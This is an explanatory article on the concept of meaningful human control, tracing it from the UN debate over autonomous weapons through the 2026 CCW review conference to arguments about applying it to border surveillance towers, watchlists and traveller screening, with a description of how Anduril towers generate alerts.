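# Meaningful human control and automated state detection: border towers, watchlists and traveller screening

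## Meaningful human control in the debate over autonomous weapons

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people with enough information, time and authority decide what a machine acts on and answer for the result. Campaigners and diplomats developed the idea for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. No treaty contains the requirement, but governments have debated it in Geneva since 2014. Some scholars and advocates would extend it to state systems that only find or list people and leave any force to officers, such as border surveillance towers and passenger screening.

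Autonomous weapons existed before the debate over them. In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on many warships can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without anyone approving the shot. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles until it picks up a radar's emissions and then dives into the radar, dates from around 1990. The newer worry is about cheap drones with image recognition. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not yet on a wide scale.

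Writers on autonomous weapons often classify them by the human's place in the "loop", the sequence of finding a target, choosing it and firing. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch, gave the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only on a person's command, as when a drone's crew releases a missile. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and fires with no human input. Human Rights Watch added that some weapons with a supervisor on the loop belong in practice with the unsupervised ones, because the supervision is so limited. That caveat turned out to matter more than the labels, which describe the person's position but not what that person knows or how many seconds there are to act.

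### How the phrase entered diplomacy

Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into circulation in 2013. It asked governments to require such control "over individual attacks". The group is named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to check whether a new weapon is lawful. Also in 2013, a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to take up the subject of autonomous weapons. The CCW is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers.

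In the law of armed conflict, an attack is an act of violence against the adversary. Most commentators accept, as Article 36 itself noted in 2019, that one attack can include several targets and several separate applications of force. Control over "individual attacks" therefore need not mean that a person approves each shot.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes based their reasoning about meaningful human control on two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for delegates to that year's expert meeting. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates they should, without a clear grasp of the situation, is not exercising meaningful control. The second premise matters more, because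 without it any weapon that a person fires by pressing a button would meet the standard.

Roff, then a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Moyes, the managing partner of Article 36, acknowledged that "meaningful" was a placeholder for a concept that states still had to define together. This made the phrase easy to accept, and many governments accepted it in broad terms, but they left open basic questions such as whether the control is over the weapon or over the whole situation in which someone uses it.

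### What the requirement contains

To define meaningful human control, Roff and Moyes first asked what gives people control over any technology, and then turned to weapons. They identified four elements.

The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. A predictable system behaves as expected within known limits, which include its setting, so a system that is predictable in a desert may not be in a town. Reliability includes failing gracefully when something breaks. A transparent system lets an operator find out what goals and reasoning it followed, through an interface built for practical users rather than ideal users in a laboratory.

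The user must have accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology, and the context in which it will operate. Good engineering does not supply information about the context, so an operator may understand a weapon perfectly but know nothing about who is in the area where it will be used.

Meaningful human control requires timely human action and a capacity for timely intervention. A person must start the process while the information behind the decision still holds, and someone or something must be able to interrupt it. Roff and Moyes allowed that for very fast systems another system or process might do the interrupting, which makes this requirement less strict than the phrase "human control" suggests.

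Finally, there has to be accountability to a certain standard. They treated this as more than blame after the event, since people who expect consequences behave differently beforehand. The main responsibility may lie with whoever most directly links the information to the use of force, but they also wanted the organisations that produced the system to be held accountable.

The list sets no threshold, so two governments can accept all four elements and still disagree about every actual weapon. Roff and Moyes made the same point when they called where to draw the line a political decision and not a purely technical one.

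In a 2021 article in *Ethics & International Affairs*, the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini argued that no single level of human control suits every weapon, and that the required level should depend on the task. They used a five-level scale that the roboticist Noel Sharkey had drawn up. At the highest level, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, the program lists targets and the person chooses from them. At the third, the program selects one target and the person must approve it. At the fourth, the program selects a target and the person has a limited time to veto it. At the lowest, the program selects and attacks alone. Much of what people call "in the loop" falls within the top three levels, which differ a good deal in how much thinking the person does.

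Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed that the strictest level of human control be the default, and that weaker control be acceptable only as an exception agreed by states. Rules would tie each exception to what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it carries out its task. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles would easily qualify for control limited to a human veto, because the targets are objects, they arrive too fast for deliberation, and the ship would otherwise be hit. A drone searching a city for fighters would not qualify. An inspector could check compliance with such rules. However, states that have failed to agree on a general principle would have to agree on many particular rules, and the rule that applies to a weapon may change in the middle of a mission.

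The United States uses a different phrase from "meaningful human control". Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the version reissued in January 2023 keeps that wording. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to review many of them before development and again before fielding. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no fixed level of judgment fits every weapon and situation, and that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon.

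The American position on flexibility is fairly close to Amoroso and Tamburrini's. The two differ mainly over the default and over whether to require human "judgment" or "control". A commander who studies an area carefully and then releases a weapon that picks its own targets there for six hours has certainly exercised judgment. Supporters of "control" want to know whether anybody controls the attack in the fifth hour, when the area may look quite different, and the American wording lets a department answer that for itself.

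### Target profiles and the objection to profiles of people

A weapon that chooses its own targets needs a description of what to look for, based on what its sensors can measure. This target profile is a pattern of sensor readings that stands in for a lawful target. An anti-vehicle mine has a crude profile, pressure above a set weight, while the Harpy has a finer one, the emissions of a radar. A target category is the class of person, object or behaviour that a system is set to look for, and engineers use a profile to put that category into a form that a machine can match. Because the weapon matches only the pattern, a mine cannot distinguish a bus from an armoured car of the same weight.

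For people, the pattern might consist of body contours, features or gestures. Article 36 objected to such profiles in a November 2019 policy note by Maya Brehm, and its first objection was legal. Whether someone may lawfully be attacked depends on matters such as membership of an organised armed group, direct participation in hostilities, or whether the person is wounded or trying to surrender. These are judgments about status and conduct, which can change from one moment to the next and which no sensor can measure directly. Detecting a rifle, even together with clothing, height and location, does not establish that a person may lawfully be attacked.

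Brehm's example was the "signature strike", a drone attack on unidentified men whose behaviour resembles that of militants. Critics had argued that the signatures did not match the legal categories and that they worked against civilian men of "military age" in particular. Humans take part before and during every such strike, but they will still hit the wrong people if the category they conscientiously apply is a bad one.

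Brehm considered two common replies. The first is to keep civilians away from the weapon, as armies do when they fence and mark minefields. She objected that anyone found inside the zone would then have to show that they were not a target, whereas the law puts the burden on the attacker and presumes in cases of doubt that a person is protected. The second is to use better software, such as the "ethical governor" proposed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, which would hold back unlawful fire. Brehm called this an imaginary fix because, in her view, applying law is not a computation.

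That part of her argument is weaker. A machine would not need to interpret the law as a judge does to make fewer mistakes than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier, and recognition software keeps improving. But much of her case would hold even if the software made no errors. She also argued that killing someone requires a reason that a person holds at the time, that someone must be able to explain afterwards why this individual became a target, and that reducing people to data points denies their dignity. These are moral claims, though, and a government that cares mainly about outcomes can reject them.

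The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), guardian of the laws of war, proposed a ban on some lethal autonomous weapons in its August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ban would cover any such weapon that is triggered by a person's presence or proximity, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not carry a significant risk of unlawful killing, including of surrendering soldiers. It also warned that the weapons, if developed, risk spreading to law enforcement and other security work, where their use would likely be incompatible with human rights law, which allows force only as a last resort.

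### Control before, during and after an attack

Somebody writes the profile long before any operator sees a target, and the operator usually cannot change it. This is the main reason most writers on the subject no longer look for control only at the moment of firing. Roff and Moyes divided control into three layers: design, purchase, testing and training before hostilities; decisions about particular attacks during them; and procedures for establishing responsibility afterwards. They were most concerned about the middle layer but thought that control could not be secured there alone, because an operator depends on technicians who keep the weapon reliable, analysts who supply the picture of the area, and designers who decided what the screen would show. They also noted that over-confidence in a system can bias its user, a problem that better training only partly solves.

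States accepted a version of this in 2019, when the CCW's members adopted eleven guiding principles and agreed that human-machine interaction could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. The July 2026 draft of the expert group's report was more detailed. According to the ICRC, it would have required states to test weapons in realistic and variable environments and make sure that the weapons' functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets were adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC called these duties essential to making human control meaningful.

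In a similar philosophical account from 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed that a system is under meaningful human control if it responds to the relevant moral reasons people have, and if its actions trace back to at least one person who properly understands what it does and their own responsibility for it. That person may be a designer. For any weapon, one can then ask who decided what it looks for, whether anyone could understand and stop it before it acted, and who is accountable for what it did.

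Spreading control this widely risks diluting it. If the designer, the procurement office and the commander each have some control, an army can call a weapon thoroughly controlled even though nobody can stop it. Article 36 insisted on control over individual attacks partly to prevent this, and that still seems right. Careful design can make an operator's decision a real one, but the designer does not know who will be at the site of an attack. How far early decisions can replace late ones depends on how much can change in between. Very little can change during a missile's two-minute flight to a warship, but while a drone searches a district overnight, nearly everything the commander knew at the start may change.

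### The UN talks after the November 2026 review conference

Formal work on a text began with a 2023 mandate. The CCW's members told their Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This wording meant that no member had to concede that the result would be a treaty. The Netherlands chaired the group and circulated successive drafts.

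The dispute over "judgment" and "control" continued in those drafts. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes delegates debating the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which combines the American term "judgment" with Article 36's "control". At that session, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, more than 70 supported it as a basis for negotiations, by Automated Decision Research's count.

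On 4 September 2026 the GGE on LAWS adopted its report by consensus, with an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, analyses the description in detail. The description covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. The group's *Rolling text* of December 2025 had instead referred to a "functionally integrated" combination.

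Sari thinks the change matters, though the chair maintained that the meaning was the same. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not functionally integrated with it, since the battery can fire without the data, but the two might well be "operating together". On Sari's reading, a sensor that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because its data may feed one, and states might then have to review it as they review weapons. A sensor that only alerts a person, who then decides, seems not to count under either wording.

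Human Rights Watch, which supports a treaty, said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The ICRC had already objected that the July draft contained no ban on weapons that target people and no longer included a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

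The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, had to decide whether to negotiate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed talks on a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law already covers the technology. The CCW has 128 members and decides by consensus, so either country could block the proposal.

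Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the last night of the talks. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of his account rely on what delegates said in the corridors. Under the text on the screen at about 2 a.m., states would still negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

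Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Løvold concluded that states that want such rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. The CCW's expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and only then will the members decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

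## Arguments for and against applying the requirement to systems that only detect

Detection systems such as border towers, watchlists of named people and passenger-screening software find, classify, track or list people or objects, and leave any force to officers. Article 36 framed its demand for meaningful human control around individual attacks, so it did not cover these systems. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), a later paper by two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, begins with the dispute over autonomous weapons but defines such control in a way that applies to any machine acting on people's behalf.

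### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account of meaningful human control on the debate about free will. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see good reason to go out and help somebody in the street but be unable to, so his behaviour does not respond to his reasons. A victim of brainwashing does respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a machine as part of the process through which people act, and turned Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions into requirements for the machine and the people around it.

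Tracking is the requirement that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If the facts were different, the output should be different too. Correct answers alone do not establish tracking. In one example, a classifier sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background, because most of the wolf pictures had snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

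Tracing requires that a system's behaviour lead back to at least one person who designs or uses it, and who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when the crash comes, but is responsible because they chose to drink before driving.

Suppose a radar on a tower in a desert near a border picks up movement. The tower's camera turns, and its software labels the moving object a person. An operator in a control room receives an alert (an output telling an officer that something matches a target category) and sends a patrol.

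To track the facts, the tower should flag a person at night, in rain, crawling or carrying a child, and should not flag a calf. If its developers trained it mainly on people walking upright in daylight, it may perform well for months and then miss somebody lying under a bush. Tracking the reasons is harder. The agency presumably wants to stop unlawful crossings, rescue people in trouble and leave residents alone, but the tower sends the same "person" alert for a smuggler, a woman with heatstroke and a rancher mending a fence. The tower alone therefore fails to track the agency's reasons. The tower and the operator together may succeed if the operator has a clear picture, enough time to study it and the power to send a medic instead of a patrol.

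Tracing can fail in the same incident without anyone behaving badly. An engineer at the manufacturer knows the software often misses people who are lying down, but assumes the border agency allows for this. The operator accepts responsibility for deciding where patrols go, but believes the tower misses nobody. As a result, nobody both knows about the flaw and accepts responsibility for the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described this failure for programmers and military commanders, and called it a responsibility gap. They would close it partly through training and partly by giving users a duty to check beforehand that a system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty to make that check possible.

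Campaigners such as the roboticist and philosopher Peter Asaro had insisted that a person decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is looser on this point, because it allows control to be exercised in advance and the relevant reasons to be those of a legislator or a designer. A tower could therefore be under meaningful human control even if nobody confirms its individual alerts.

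They also accepted that a controlled system may serve a bad purpose. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon controls it, and is guilty for that reason. A government that deliberately pointed its towers at a village it disliked could also satisfy both conditions. Meaningful human control can show whether people are really deciding, but not that surveillance is justified.

### From cars and operating theatres to military advice

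Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied their account to automated cars, where the relevant reasons are mainly the traffic rules that public authorities set rather than drivers' habits. Engineers can improve tracking by changing the road as well as the car. For example, a car that handles cyclists badly may be acceptable in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. Tracing depends on whether drivers are psychologically able to do what the manufacturer expects, such as suddenly taking over after an hour of watching, and a licence or an instruction in the manual does not show that they are.

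Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) listed further uses in *Meaningful human control*, including convoys of automated lorries, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and the moderation of social media. In surgery, as in driving, a professional remains formally in charge while a machine does part of a physical task. The surgeon's responsibility depends on whether they can follow what the robot is doing and stop it before it injures the patient.

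The same paper describes an imagined hiring system that is much closer to border screening. Software scores recorded interviews by facial expression, tone of voice and choice of words. The employer sets a pass mark and the software lists the applicants who go through, but neither the employer nor the applicants learn how it reached the scores. Nobody suffers physical harm, yet the program has sorted people by a category that nobody involved can explain. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argued that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control such a system, so an employer who cannot examine the scores should not automatically be blamed for them.

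By 2026 it had become common to extend the requirement for meaningful human control to other kinds of system. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argued for meaningful human control of the US Defense Department's AI. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) applied the concept to state cyber operations. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, applied it to swarms of drones that search disaster areas, where operators supervise a combined picture rather than steer each aircraft. These swarms are detection systems, and Longo's standard for them is that people can "understand, contest and answer for" what the system does.

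In *Programmed to Obey*, the international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) give a reason for stopping earlier. They oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons obey the law better than soldiers do. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but never oblige them to. A soldier with an enemy in his sights can let the man go, out of pity or for no particular reason, and Shany and Shereshevsky regard that freedom as part of human dignity. It also lets the enemy hope to be spared. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, uses force to the full extent its instructions allow.

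Shany and Shereshevsky concluded that the argument does not carry over directly to AI that only recommends targets. They granted, for the sake of argument, that officers often defer to the software because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. But they argued that an officer who defers has still chosen to do so, and that courts likewise hold soldiers responsible for crimes committed under heavy pressure from comrades and superiors. They left aside whether such systems are accurate and whether people can verify their output, though they thought the systems' legality mostly depends on these questions.

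A border tower is further removed from the use of force than a program that recommends targets, so by this reasoning the special objection to autonomous weapons does not apply to it. That seems right when the operator is free to ignore an alert, but less so elsewhere in border control. The freedom that Shany and Shereshevsky defend exists because the law of war permits force without requiring it. Border agencies often do require action, and an officer ordered to search every flagged traveller cannot let one through unsearched. If software refuses a passenger at online check-in, there may be no officer who can overrule it.

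Their test is also easy to pass, because it requires only a formal power to refuse. Roff and Moyes had started from the opposite premise, that pressing a button because a computer indicates it should be pressed is not meaningful control. Much of the disagreement over extending the requirement is about which premise is right. Most detection systems already pass if a formal choice is enough, but if the choice must be informed, someone has to examine each system to find out whether it passes.

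### The case for extension

Detection depends on target categories just as attack does. Brehm objected that target profiles replace a judgment about a person with a pattern that sensors can match, and developers of detection systems make the same replacement. Because radar cannot measure unlawful entry, a border tower detects people instead. An agency has no record of who will commit a crime next month, so it writes a screening rule, a set of traits or travel patterns that marks a traveller for closer checks without naming anyone in advance. Developers and agencies make these choices before any operator looks at a screen. Longo makes this point about search drones, whose operators see only what software has already filtered, combined and scored.

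E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* argues that humans lose control in these supporting functions, well before a weapon fires. Its main example is a US Patriot missile battery in Iraq that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 after the system mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. The crew had the final say on launching but lacked the information they needed to doubt the identification. A tower operator normally has more time than a missile crew, but one who sees the desert only through the tower has much the same difficulty contradicting it.

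The outputs also have consequences for people's bodies and freedom. An alert may bring armed officers to somebody in the dark, and a match on a passenger list may lead to questioning, detention or refusal of boarding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven named freedom and privacy alongside life and physical integrity as interests that call for human control. On their view, what a person stands to lose matters more than whether the machine is armed. Some detection systems also operate close to the use of force. Janes describes surveillance towers by the American defence company Anduril, for use at British military sites, that alert operators to intruders and drones and then present options for "mitigation or engagement".

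A further argument is that responsibility can be lost between the vendor, the agency and the operator. The vendor can say that it sold a tool that only advises, the agency that it bought an approved product, and the operator that the screen showed a match. Longo expects the blame to fall on the operator nearest the system, whom he calls a "moral crumple zone", a term from earlier research that refers to the part of a car that absorbs a crash. This is unfair to the operator and leaves the fault in place, because disciplining one person does not change the software or the purchasing rules. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to change anything. A sensor that only raises alerts may also escape the legal review that armies must give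 new weapons.

Supporters also fear that lax practice in milder uses will lower the standard for lethal ones. The political scientist Ingvild Bode documents such a slide within the military in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025). In the 1960s, designers of air defence systems began handing tasks to machines because crews could not react fast enough to low-flying missiles. Operators became supervisors who had nothing to do for long stretches, then a few seconds to authorise fire. By one estimate, 89 states now have air defence systems. Decades of routine made this arrangement seem appropriate, though no conference ever agreed that a few seconds were enough. Bode finds the same acceptance of reduced control in loitering munitions, such as the Harpy, and in software that helps choose targets.

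Her cases all come from the military, so they do not show that habits formed at a border carry over into war. Technology clearly does carry over. Warrior Maven's *US Special Ops, Anduril Pioneer New AI-Capable Drone Defense System* describes how Anduril spent 11 months adapting equipment developed for base and border protection to detect cruise missiles, which it demonstrated in 2021. The towers ran on Lattice, the company's software for combining sensor data. The OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025) reports that the US Army chose Lattice in November 2025 to control fire against drones. Army Technology reports that Lattice carried out four successful live-fire interceptions in a seven-day trial beforehand, and that it serves both defence and civilian customers.

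The same product can be used in both border alert systems and weapons, and an engineer who loosens a setting for one customer may well carry the change over to another. That is a reason to monitor the shared software, but it is weak evidence that border practice erodes standards for killing.

### Objections and replies

Opponents of extending the requirement can argue that killing cannot be undone, whereas an officer who wrongly stops a traveller can apologise and let them continue. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which examines attitudes to military AI in nine countries, starts from the distinctive moral and legal status of lethal force and predicts that the public will support lethal uses less than non-lethal ones. Other law also covers milder harms already, so a second standard might only add confusion. In the United States, constitutional due process generally entitles people to notice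 and a hearing when the state takes away their liberty or property. European data protection law gives people rights over the records that authorities keep about them. Shany and Shereshevsky note that human rights law has become the leading source of rules on privacy and data protection even in wartime.

This objection is a good reason for looser control over many alerts. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose that AI decide routine matters, make proposals under human supervision where the risk is moderate, and only assist where the risk is high. Alerts are hard to place on this scale because the same alert can lead to a two-minute conversation or to a deportation. Some of these later steps are as irreversible as firing a weapon, since a correction is of little use to someone whom a state has already sent back to their persecutors.

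Legal remedies usually begin after a decision and depend on the person knowing about it. A traveller who never learns that a screening rule singled them out cannot appeal. Even a successful appeal normally settles one person's case and leaves the rule in place for everyone else. Meaningful human control would add to these remedies because it applies before the output takes effect and extends to whoever wrote the rule.

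The vagueness of "meaningful human control" is a more awkward problem. Roff and Moyes admitted that "meaningful" was a placeholder, the United States has criticised the term as subjective, and Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes it as "a loaded political concept". Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) aims to resolve an ambiguity in existing accounts of it. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command", arguing that control conflicts with autonomy, including the autonomy that commanders give their subordinates.

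Extending the requirement to new fields makes this worse, because each one broadens the term. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, in a chapter of Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), would widen it from weapons to the military institutions that use them, and then to whether a public can stop its government from starting an illegal war. Her example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Her point about democracy is serious, but if one phrase covers a missile, a lorry convoy and the decision to invade a country, diplomats in Geneva may reasonably wonder what campaigners want them to ban.

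Extending the requirement to detection risks diluting it, and the best protection is to replace the phrase "meaningful human control" with conditions an inspector can check. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to exercise independent judgment, instead of accepting the claim that a human is in the loop. These tests may suit detection better than warfare, because a screening office can handle thousands of alerts a month and keep a record of each. An auditor could then count how often reviewers overruled the software and how long they took.

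A third difficulty is that surveillance involves no individual attack for a person to control. A tower scans all night, and a watchlist system may check every booking. Nobody could approve each sweep of a radar, so a rule requiring that would make no sense.

Some weapons already present the same difficulty, however. Bode reports that the anti-personnel loitering munitions she examined can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours, so the person who launches one may not know which target it will strike. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* summarises the work of the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, who found that military control is spread over a whole cycle of planning and targeting rather than located at the trigger. For detection, the natural place to require a decision is where an output begins to change what happens to somebody, such as when a patrol is dispatched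 or a traveller is searched or refused boarding.

That answer does not cover harms that occur without a dispatch or refusal, such as when a person avoids a clinic or a church because a camera monitors the road. Limits on where cameras may point and how long agencies may keep the footage protect that person better than any operator's judgment would. The objection therefore partly succeeds, because privacy law is the better tool for this kind of harm.

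The remaining objection concerns missed detections, where a person in the target category produces no alert. In a desert or at sea, the worst mistake may be failing to send help. If every alert has to wait for approval and the operator is busy, people can die during the delay, and a system that called for help automatically would be safer.

Aviation offers a way round this. Collision-avoidance systems give pilots last-second instructions for avoiding another aircraft, and pilots follow them by default. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a pilot can still override the system, for instance when the other aircraft is plainly ignoring its own instructions. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) generalises this arrangement, so that people accept the output of a demonstrably reliable system by default and a human arbiter steps in when there is evidence against it. A border agency could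 let an alert start a rescue automatically but require a person's decision before any arrest. But the same officers may do both jobs, in which case the rescuers are also the police, and people in danger may hide from them.

Automatic dispatch would also not help someone the system never registers. Longo warns that rescuers may come to treat only the people a system detects as entitled to help, and so overlook needs that it measures badly. The number of people a tower misses depends partly on how sensitive its developers or the agency make it, but greater sensitivity also produces more false positives, which are alerts about things outside the target category. In an invented example, 10,000 things move past a tower in one week, and 100 of them are people. At one setting, the software flags 95 of the people and 2 per cent of everything else, producing 198 false positives. A more sensitive setting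 flags 99 of the people but 5 per cent of everything else, producing 495 false positives.

The second setting finds four more people, any of whom might have died, but roughly doubles the number of alerts the operator must check. A tired operator may then dismiss a real one. Which setting is better depends on how one weighs missing a person against the operator's attention and the privacy of residents. Someone other than the operator usually makes that choice.

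### Three questions to ask of any detection system

The replies have narrowed the requirement. It does not demand human approval of every output, and it does not determine whether a state should watch a border. The narrower requirement can be applied to an actual system through three questions, each answered with facts about particular people.

**Who set the categories the system looks for?** This question comes from the tracking condition, since a system can respond only to reasons that somebody built into it. The answer should cover both the label and the sensitivity setting, and whether anyone can change either. A legislature may have defined the category in public, an official may have written it in secret, or a vendor may have fixed it by choosing training images without regarding this as a policy decision. Suchman's argument also applies, because the people in whose name an agency acts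 have some claim to know what it is looking for.

**Could a person understand and reverse an output before it took effect?** An output takes effect when an alert or a match begins to affect somebody. To reverse it before then, a person needs a source of information other than the system, enough time to use it, and the authority to decide differently without being penalised. A missed detection produces no output to reverse, so the equivalent question is whether anyone could find out by other means, such as a phone call from a relative, that somebody was out there, and could then act on it.

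Tracing requires someone who understood the system's limits and knew they would be responsible for its effects. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that this person must have had the power to do something about those effects. An operator who could not have known that the software misses people lying down does not qualify, even if the duty roster names them, but a procurement chief who read the test results and signed the contract might.

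## How US autonomous border towers turn a sensor signal into an alert

In 2018, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that runs the Border Patrol, began testing towers that find people without an operator steering the camera. It tried four near San Diego, had bought 56 more by July 2020 and wanted another 140, according to Route Fifty's *CBP expands border surveillance tower network* (2020). Anduril, a defence company whose Lattice software also runs on weapons, makes the towers. Each is a solar-powered mast with a radar, cameras and a computer, built for places without mains electricity.

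### From radar return to alert

The radar sweeps the ground and picks up anything that moves. A radar return shows position and speed but little about shape, so a cow and a person may look alike at this stage. The tower then turns a camera towards the movement, and software searches the picture for "items of interest", CBP's term for what it wants a tower to detect and track. CBP's July 2020 announcement, *Autonomous surveillance towers along the southwest border*, gives people and vehicles as examples.

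Next, the software classifies the object. Programs of this kind usually give the object a score for each class they know and report a match only if the score passes a threshold. CBP wrote that the towers can tell whether an item is "a human, animal, or vehicle without operator intervention". The statement comes from a privacy threshold analysis, a short form that helps privacy staff at CBP's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), judge whether a system needs a full privacy assessment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, quoted the form in April 2026.

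Tracking joins successive sightings into one path, so the operator sees a single moving object instead of getting a new alert for every picture. EFF reports that towers in CBP's current buying programme can automatically detect and track objects up to 7.5 miles away but help agents classify them only at 3 miles, with some variation by region. Classification is harder at long range because a person at 7.5 miles covers about a sixth as many pixels as one at 3 miles at the same zoom. A tower may therefore follow something for miles before the software or an agent can tell with any confidence what it is.

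The operator then receives an alert with a location and images. In answers that the campaign group Privacy International published, Anduril (2019) said operators could open live video but more typically received a few still images with each alert. They could dismiss the alert, or view the image feed and decide whether to respond. CBP likewise said that agents make the final decision about what the item is and whether it poses a threat, according to Construction Dive's summary of the 2020 announcement.

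Nobody intervenes between the radar's first return and the alert. A person can correct a wrong label on something the software has picked out, but is unlikely to notice what it left out unless they happen to be watching the live video at the right moment.

It therefore matters whether animals produce alerts. An agent alerted to an "animal" can look at the picture and see that it is a person, but without an alert the agent would miss the person. Anduril wrote in 2019 that operators receive an alert when a sensor detects a person, a vehicle or a drone, a list that leaves out animals. CBP's form lists animals among the items of interest and then describes alerts about items of interest in general. Agents have described software that classified groups of people as cattle, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

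### The older towers and the plan to automate them

CBP's older towers leave more of this work to people. EFF distinguishes two main types on the southern border. Remote video towers, made by General Dynamics and found mostly along the border fence, usually have two sets of daylight and infrared cameras and a laser illuminator. This configuration has no radar, so an agent in a control room has to pan and zoom the cameras and notice movement on a screen. Integrated fixed towers, made by the Israeli company Elbit, add a radar that can point the operator towards something, but the operator traditionally had to aim the camera and judge what it was.

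Rosenthal (2026), in *What AI surveillance sees in the Borderlands*, describes watching an agent steer a camera by hand at a Border Patrol open house in Marfa, Texas, 60 miles from the Rio Grande. He zoomed in on the neighbourhood beyond the fence and panned across houses, including hers. She could read the sign at a petrol station half a mile away.

An operator steering a camera by hand misses whatever they are not looking at, which is nearly everything on a long night shift. Classification software does not have lapses of attention, but its mistakes tend to repeat. If it often fails to recognise people who are lying down, it will do so at every tower running the same version, and operators will not notice the pattern because they never see the missed cases.

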